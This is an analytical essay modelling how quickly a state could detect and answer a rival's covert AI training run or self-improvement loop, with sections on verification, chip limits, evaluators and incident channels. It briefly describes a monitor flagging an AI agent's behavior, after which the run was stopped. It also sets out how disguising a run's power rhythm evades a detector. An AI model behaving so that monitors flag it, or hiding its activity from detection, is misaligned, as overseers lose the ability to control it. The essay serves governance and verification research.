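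This calculation comes from search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed for hunting submarines. *Comparison of Innovative Strategies for the Coverage Problem* (2025), on underwater robots, still uses his exponential model, and *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) lists it among the most frequently used. The closest published work on AI is *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), in which the economist Gan compares the time a country has to answer a secret advance with the delays in answering it. Gan uses the same exponential to turn a monthly risk of AI catastrophe into a probability. A risk of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which the exponential converts to a probability of about 11%.

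As with the margin, R is less than the sum of its three lags if the steps overlap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an automatic shutdown can act before anyone understands the problem, but a foreign government can't count on having one.

### Four dashes

All the inputs below are illustrative. Three months for R could consist of one month to assess the signal, six weeks to decide and two weeks to respond. Assessment took 17 days for the Soviet bomb in 1949 and at least two months for DeepSeek's R1. Decisions might take from a week to four months, so a total of three months assumes that the government acts fairly quickly.

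Six months for m is harder to defend because it implies a 15% chance of detection each month, higher than the 2% to 10% used earlier for a covert site. That rate might suit a rival with good satellites and a few well-placed sources.

| Dash | D | Latest useful signal | Chance of acting in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New site, then a training run | 24 months | Month 21 | 97% |
| Self-improvement loop on existing chips | 12 months | Month 9 | 78% |
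| Training run on existing chips | 5 months | Month 2 | 28% |
| Fast loop | 2 months | None | 0 |

The first duration allows 15 months for construction, five for training and four for delays. The second falls within the planning range of six months to three years for a loop. The third is roughly the length of the 145-day run on 100,000 chips. The fast loop is well below the planning range. In the model with r at 1.5, ten doublings would fit into two months only if the first doubling took about two weeks.

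Nuclear history gives some support to the high figure for slow projects. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), early inspectors missed some undeclared sites, but every weapons program behind them was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. Slow detection can be enough against a project that takes years. The 97% still depends on m, though, and falls to 66% if the owner hides the site well enough to cut the monthly chance of detection to 5%.

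The formula also gives the chance only that country B could act in time. If its leaders had an even chance of deciding to act, the 78% would fall to 39%. Country A, which would gain 100 from success and lose 20 from failure, would hold back only if it put the chance of failure above 83%. Even if country A is sure that country B will respond if it can and that the response will work, only the dash that needs a new site, out of the four, has a chance of failure that high.

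### Changing one input at a time

Suppose telemetry cuts the mean detection lag from six months to a week, or 0.25 months. Separately, suppose preparation cuts R from three months to one. The shorter R would require an assessment as fast as the one in 1949, a decision within a week, and sabotage that takes effect within days.

| Dash | m = 6, R = 3 | Telemetry only: m = 0.25, R = 3 | Faster response only: m = 6, R = 1 | Both: m = 0.25, R = 1 |
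|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 97% | Nearly 100% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 12 months | 78% | Nearly 100% | 84% | Nearly 100% |
| 5 months | 28% | Nearly 100% | 49% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 months | 0 | 0 | 15% | 98% |

Telemetry nearly guarantees a timely response to the five-month run. It doesn't help against the two-month loop, because even if country B noticed the loop on the first day, it would respond a month too late. A faster response alone would help little against the loop, because country B would have one month to get a signal that takes six months on average.

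With telemetry in place, small changes in R can matter a lot. Against the two-month loop, the chance is zero if R is two months and 86% if R is six weeks. A government that already has good sensors might therefore gain more by cutting two weeks of argument than by improving the sensors further.

Errors in the duration also matter more when the dash is short. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 proposal for an enforceable pause, recommends aiming for a breakout time of two to three years because progress is nonlinear and hard to predict. Its author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months. Both errors are threefold, but with R at three months and m at six months, the first lowers the chance of acting in time from 99.6% to 78%, and the second lowers it from 78% to 15%.

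A dash can get shorter even while everyone keeps an agreement. In Gan's example, two rivals pause frontier development but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years it would need 5.74 months, and its rival's chance of acting in time, using the same R and m, would fall from 78% to 37%. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader from the start would need only 4.4 months, which would give its rival a 21% chance. Gan presents these durations as a scenario, and they rest partly on the AI Futures Project's judgments, but it is plausible that a dash would get shorter wherever chips keep accumulating.

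### Why an average duration misleads

Nobody knows which dash a rival would attempt. Suppose an estimator gives a 50% chance to the 12-month loop, 30% to the five-month run and 20% to the two-month loop. With R at three months and m at six, the chance of acting in time is

0.5 × 78% + 0.3 × 28% + 0.2 × 0 = 47%

The average dash lasts 7.9 months, for which the formula gives 56%. This is too optimistic because the extra months of a long dash don't make up for the missing months of a short one. Lengthening the dash from 7.9 to 12 months adds 22 percentage points, but shortening it to two months reduces the result to zero. The two shorter dashes together have half the probability but account for almost four-fifths of the failures.

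Using an average can also make the estimate too pessimistic. If there is an 80% chance of a two-month dash and a 20% chance of a five-month one, the average is 2.6 months. This is less than R, so the formula gives a zero chance of stopping the dash, but the true chance is about 6%. Averaging R causes the same problem. If R is equally likely to be one month or five, its average is three months, and the formula gives the two-month loop no chance of being stopped, but the true chance is nearly 8%. Calculating the probability for each possibility and then averaging the results avoids both errors.

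Access to the weights of existing models may matter more than anything else in the estimate. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of a group that proposes halting production of chips suited to training, argues that going far beyond today's frontier models would take a cheater hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, while deceiving the world throughout. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that a small amount of further training on existing models might be enough to produce dangerous AI, which could make early warning very difficult.

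Someone persuaded by the first argument might put 80% on the 12-month dash, 15% on the five-month one and 5% on the two-month one, which gives an estimate of 66%. Someone worried about the second might put 20%, 30% and 50% on the same three dashes, which gives 24%. The recent gains from reinforcement learning make the second worry hard to dismiss, but they don't show that another short burst of training would be enough for a decisive advantage.

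### How the estimate goes wrong

The constant detection rate is the formula's most doubtful assumption. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a program that looks for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of training in a data center's power use. The test simulated 200 day-long runs whose owner disguised the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step. The program flagged 44% of the runs within an hour. At a constant rate, it would have flagged 97% within six hours and all but about one in a million within a day. It actually flagged 75% within six hours and 87% within a day, and it would never have flagged 25 of the runs.

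The runs' rhythms differed in speed. The program found the easy runs early and kept missing the difficult ones, so watching for longer helped less than the formula implies. When this happens, the share of projects found rises quickly and then levels off. If the meter can't detect one run in eight, telemetry alone has at most about an 87% chance of detecting the five-month run. Records of real detections can hide this problem because they include only the projects that somebody found, so a mean lag calculated from them will be too short.

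The rate can also change during a project. It would probably fall once a hidden site was finished, although *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* suggests that maintenance might still reveal a data center in the sea. In a self-improvement loop, the signs may come late. The takeoff in Gan's model lasts 18 months, and the AI needs about 15 of them to get halfway from automated coding to surpassing human scientists in every field. With R at three months and m at six, the formula gives a 92% chance of acting in time. But a signal would have to come by month 15 to be useful, so if outsiders could notice nothing until after the halfway point, the true chance would be zero.

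Changing one input at a time also misses the possibility that the lags will lengthen together. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recounts an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behavior within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run after another two and a half hours. But if one incident produced 5,000 flags and the staff could review 50 a week, they would need almost two years to clear the backlog.

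A foreign intelligence service could face the same trouble on a larger scale during a war scare, when its analysts and leaders would both be busy. For the 12-month loop, doubling m alone lowers the chance of acting in time from 78% to 53%, and doubling R alone lowers it to 63%. If both double, the chance falls to 39%, and for the five-month run it falls to zero. An estimator can check the service's records to see whether detection and assessment were slow in the same weeks. A state planning a dash might choose to begin when both are slow.

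A project will also try to avoid whatever detection methods its rivals use. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), a model of secret nuclear programs, puts the chance of detection at 50% when detection and concealment technology are evenly matched and lets it change as one side pulls ahead. An estimator should expect m to grow after rivals learn how a project was caught. If a method that regularly found projects stops finding any, and nothing else suggests that there are fewer projects, m may have grown.

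However, disguising a run can slow it down. The disguise that worked best against Kimpson and colleagues' program made a small model need 93% more computing to reach the same quality. If that held for a frontier model, the five-month run would take 9.7 months on the same chips, and a rival without telemetry would have a 67% chance of acting in time instead of 28%. The 93% figure comes from a model with only 30 million weights and may not apply to a frontier model, but the possible delay is a reason not to lengthen m for a disguised run without also adjusting D.

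Finally, the formula ignores signals that come before the dash. If 12 months of visible construction preceded the two-month loop, Country B could notice at any point in the first 11 months and still have at least three months before the loop finished. Its chance of acting in time would then be 84% instead of zero, provided its leaders would respond to construction.

Early preparations may also leave too little evidence. In the AI Futures Project's plan for a verified pause, China could begin diverting chips a year before the agreement. The project estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing this way without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, as quoted in a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*. The project says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain.

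The records list early signals as negative detection lags, and averaging them with the other lags can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose observers spot half of all projects six months before the dash starts and the other half 12 months after. The mean lag is three months, which gives a 95% chance of acting in time against a 12-month loop. But with R at three months, a signal must arrive by month nine, so the signals in month 12 come three months too late and the true chance is 50%.

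## Ways to lengthen the warning

In the formula for the chance of acting in time, doubling the length of the dash has the same effect as halving both the mean detection lag and the time needed to respond. For the five-month training run on existing chips, either change raises country B's chance from 28% to 69%. Which is better depends on what each costs, how soon it could start and whether the rival has to agree to it.

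### Limits on chips and training

With fewer chips, a training run takes longer. The 145-day run needs 14.5 million chip-days, so it would take two years in a state limited to 20,000 H100s and three years in a state limited to 13,000. The limit would have to tighten as methods improved. If a year of software progress cut the compute needed to a third, keeping the run at two years would require a limit of about 6,600 chips.

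The September 2026 proposal to base an AI pause on breakout time applies the logic of the Iran deal. Under the proposal, a skilled and well-funded team starting from the best permitted models should need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, defined as fully autonomous self-improvement and the ability to carry out attacks with biological weapons.

The author argues that slow-moving institutions should have at least one actual year to react. The author admits this figure is arbitrary, though many organizations hold their top-level meetings once a year. The target is set higher, at two to three years, to allow for error in the estimate. A three-year target still leaves one year if the estimate is too long by a factor of three, and a two-year target does if it is too long by a factor of two.

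Governments could reach the target by limiting chips, the models that remain in use, or both. In the author's illustration, a pause that permits GPT-6 might give the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model and twice as many chips. The author believes full self-improvement is only one to two years away at current rates, so freezing models where they are would leave too little time unless chip limits were very tight. The author is inclined to destroy the weights of GPT-6 and a few other leading models. If somebody leaked a more efficient training method, the authority running the pause could tighten the limits again.

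Destroying products that millions of people use would be expensive, and it would set developers back only to the level of the best open-weight models. A deeper problem is that nobody can measure an AI breakout time. Forecasts of how long a self-improvement loop would last have differed by a factor of four or more, which exceeds the error the author allows for. Still, a ceiling chosen with speed in mind is safer than one chosen only because the permitted models seem harmless.

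*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

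Sixteen H100s running at 40% efficiency would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The 145-day run needs 500 times as much compute. To finish it within a year, a cheater would need about 40,000 chips, or 2,500 hidden groups of 16 that could somehow train one model together.

The ban is strict, allowing only about a quarter of the training that DeepSeek's R1 took. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. People could keep using existing models, but the halt might last for decades. The team concedes that the world would lose some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might leak secrets. It accepts all this because it thinks racing to superintelligence could end in human extinction.

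A fixed limit on training compute would become less effective as software improves. If training efficiency triples each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match today's 145-day run in less than six years. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress suggests that efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, which would cut that to less than three years. The draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms and lets the signatories change the thresholds. But inspectors would have much more difficulty policing this research than counting chips.

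The agreement also needs nearly everyone to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might give about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by only the United States and China might give a couple of years before another country did. They acknowledge that the political will for an agreement doesn't exist. The AI Futures Project's plan for a pause of a couple of years also lacks political support, and Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed.

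A state can lengthen its rival's dash without the rival's consent by denying it chips. The Institute for Progress puts America's lead over China at about eight months and its computing advantage at about tenfold. It thinks tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines could raise the computing advantage to well over a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. According to an American industry estimate, stopping distillation might add another seven months. In November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent abroad, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

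Export controls give Washington more warning of a Chinese dash, but they don't do the same for Beijing if the dash is American. They may also make Beijing more afraid of being left behind and push it toward chips made in China, which are harder for foreigners to count. The Institute for Progress counters that a longer lead would let American companies use more of their computing power for safety. It would, but China would have to trust the companies to use the lead that way.

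### Noticing sooner

If states declared their large data centers, an undeclared one would be suspicious for that reason alone. Declarations would also explain many innocent signals. Suppose declarations cut the share of innocent sites showing the first indicator from 5% to 1% in the example of 1,000 suspicious sites. A site showing that indicator would then have a 62% chance of hiding a dash instead of 25%, and the analysts might not need to spend another month looking for a second indicator.

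The main objection is that a declaration gives the rival a list of targets. This matters less for the largest sites, which satellites can already find, than for small or secret ones.

Declarations are worth more if the rival can check them, and few people are working on that. The Institute for Progress says barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification, even by some optimistic counts. It wants the government and the AI industry to form a consortium that would fund prototypes and build a fully verifiable data center. The consortium would also run a contest in which each team gets a cluster of chips drawing less than one megawatt and signs mock agreements with the others. Teams would win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team had cheated. The contest would measure how often cheating is detected when people are trying to hide it, which is important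 for estimating the detection lag. However, a cluster that small is much easier to watch than a whole country.

Governments can improve their spying without anyone else's consent. The Institute for Progress wants American agencies to put their work on Chinese technology into a single organization, where analysts could read all the raw intercepts and agents' reports and consult outside AI specialists. That might prevent a repeat of 1949, when the CIA's estimators had little contact with its scientists. It would also let one disloyal analyst betray many more sources.

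### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders know little about how much of AI research is now automated. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that no frontier company reports on this systematically. Evaluators working inside a company could notice recursive self-improvement even if the company's buildings and power use stayed the same.

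In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. The best evidence since then of what such access can achieve is METR's 11-week study at Anthropic. Anthropic had invited METR to check a claim in its August risk report, so the study did not directly test the pledge.

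METR saw test scores for three internal models that outperformed every public model, as Rodriguez describes. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the overall pace of progress had not changed. The acceleration was clear once the internal models were included. It had begun around October 2025, so the public learned of it about 13 months late. A permanent evaluator would probably have noticed sooner, though not at once, because it takes several new models to reveal a change in trend.

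The company still controls what information it releases. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report included the analysis of what might slow further progress. A Chinese official who read the public version would have to trust an American evaluator's account of an American company. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, to place its own staff in the companies, but this would inform only the American government, not the Chinese government.

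A government that ordered a dash could send the evaluators home. But if their presence was public knowledge, their departure would give rivals a signal on the first day.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

Leaders can decide faster if they have already agreed on what evidence would justify each step. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress proposes pacing it with if-then rules. Experts would specify which kinds of automated research are too risky. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move people and chips to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Progress could still be much faster than it is today.

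The Institute says the automation of AI research does not yet justify pacing, and warns that a slowdown could delay economic growth and new medical treatments. Fist and colleagues write that they "aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides," especially if governments regulate badly. They recommend preparing anyway, with measures that would be useful even if the risks never appeared. They fear that without preparation, a frightened public might demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centers.

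The case for preparation is stronger than the case for pacing itself. In August the Institute for Progress could still cite independent tests that showed no recent acceleration, but METR's findings have since weakened that reason for doubt. Writing the rules would also make officials work out what a dangerous degree of automation looks like, which would help them recognize it in other countries.

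Even with a threshold, people may disagree about whether it has been crossed. Anthropic set one at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. It planned to have much stronger security and internal monitoring by then. In August it said it had not reached that point. METR's range for the speed-up extends to both sides of the threshold, though METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has probably crossed it.

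Rival governments with worse data would have even more room to disagree. They could treat the threshold as crossed once the top of the estimated range reached it, which would give earlier warning but cause more false alarms. Or they could choose something easier to count, such as chips, though that would measure danger less directly.

Rehearsals can shorten the decision and response lags further. In 1963 the Pentagon took four and a half months to plan an air attack on China's nuclear program, about as long as the whole 145-day run. A government with a plan ready and the arguments practiced might decide in a week. But preparing sabotage may require breaking into a rival's systems years ahead, and a rival that found the intrusion could take it for the start of an attack. Preparing questions, sanctions and offers is less risky.

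### The US-China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such a channel could shorten assessment by getting a quick explanation of an alarming signal. Suppose innocent owners give a convincing explanation within a day 90% of the time, and owners hiding a dash do so a third of the time. An unconvincing answer would then raise the probability of a dash from 25% to 69%, and a convincing one would lower it to 11%. Country B would learn this in a day instead of a month. These rates are invented, and a government that had prepared its lies would be convincing more than a third of the time.

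The U.S.-China AI incident channel was still only a plan in mid-November. The September summit in Washington had ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led a first round of talks that month. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round would be on November 27. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the two countries planned to establish the channel (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). He also said he expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

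Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, object that the American and Chinese governments don't have the information that an AI safety channel between them would carry. No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The FRONTIER Act, which would make them report critical incidents within 72 hours, has stalled in Congress. China's government has more power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies. America's testing center has $15 million a year, and the Institute for Progress wants it to have at least $84 million.

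Each country can fix these problems by itself. Even a well-informed government could stay silent about a dash, so the channel is more useful for clearing up accidents and false alarms than for learning of a secret project.

### Automatic responses

A government could save more time by having a given signal trigger a response automatically, without a decision. The table shows the effect on the worked estimate, where assessment takes one of country B's three months and the decision takes six weeks.

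| What country B removes | Five-month run | Two-month loop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 0 |
| The decision lag | 44% | 8% |
| The assessment and decision lags | 53% | 22% |

An automatic response also makes the threat more believable. If country A's leaders were certain that country B would respond, they would put the chance of being stopped at 64% rather than 51%.

Responding this quickly removes the chance to catch a mistake. If country B acted on the first indicator alone, three out of four sites it hit would be innocent. All 111 false alerts that came before the first Soviet bomb would also have triggered an automatic response.

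Keeping the assessment but making the response to it automatic avoids most of these errors, but leaders would lose the chance to weigh things that no trigger includes, such as a negotiation that is about to succeed. They might also switch the system off in a crisis, and a rival that expected this would not be deterred.

In November Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that no major operation should start without a person involved. This seems to count against automatic sabotage, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it will work. The agreement might not cover a simple tripwire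 that uses no AI, or a covert cyberattack that nobody calls a major operation. Human approval can also become a formality. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

Automation makes more sense for steps that do little harm if the alarm is false. A first indicator could automatically trigger extra satellite images, a message to the president and a demand for an explanation within 24 hours. If such a step does a hundredth of the harm it could prevent, it is worth taking once the probability of a dash exceeds 1%, and after the first indicator that probability is 25%. People would still decide whether to carry out sabotage, but they would start considering it days or weeks earlier.

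### What one state can do alone

The ratings below are rough judgments, and "within a year" means that the option could be working by the end of 2027.

| Option | Needs the rival's consent? | Within a year? |
|---|---|---|
| A pause set by breakout time, or MIRI's training limits | Yes | Very unlikely |
| Export controls | No | Yes, but the rival keeps the chips it has |
| Declared sites with inspections | Yes | Possible for a few sites |
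| Evaluators inside a country's own companies | No | Yes |
| Better intelligence on foreign AI | No | Reorganization, yes; new sources may take years |
| Thresholds shared by rivals | Yes | Guidelines, perhaps; binding rules, no |
| A government's own thresholds and rehearsals | No | Yes |
| US-China incident channel | Yes | Likely |
| Automatic questions and alerts | No | Yes |
| Automatic sabotage | No | Only where access already exists |

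Suppose a year of work on the options that need no consent cut country B's mean detection lag from six months to four, and its response time from three months to two. Its chance of acting in time would rise from 78% to 92% against the 12-month loop, and from 28% to 53% against the five-month run. Its chance against the two-month loop would still be zero. To have any chance against that loop, country B would have to respond even faster or persuade country A to accept limits that slow the loop.
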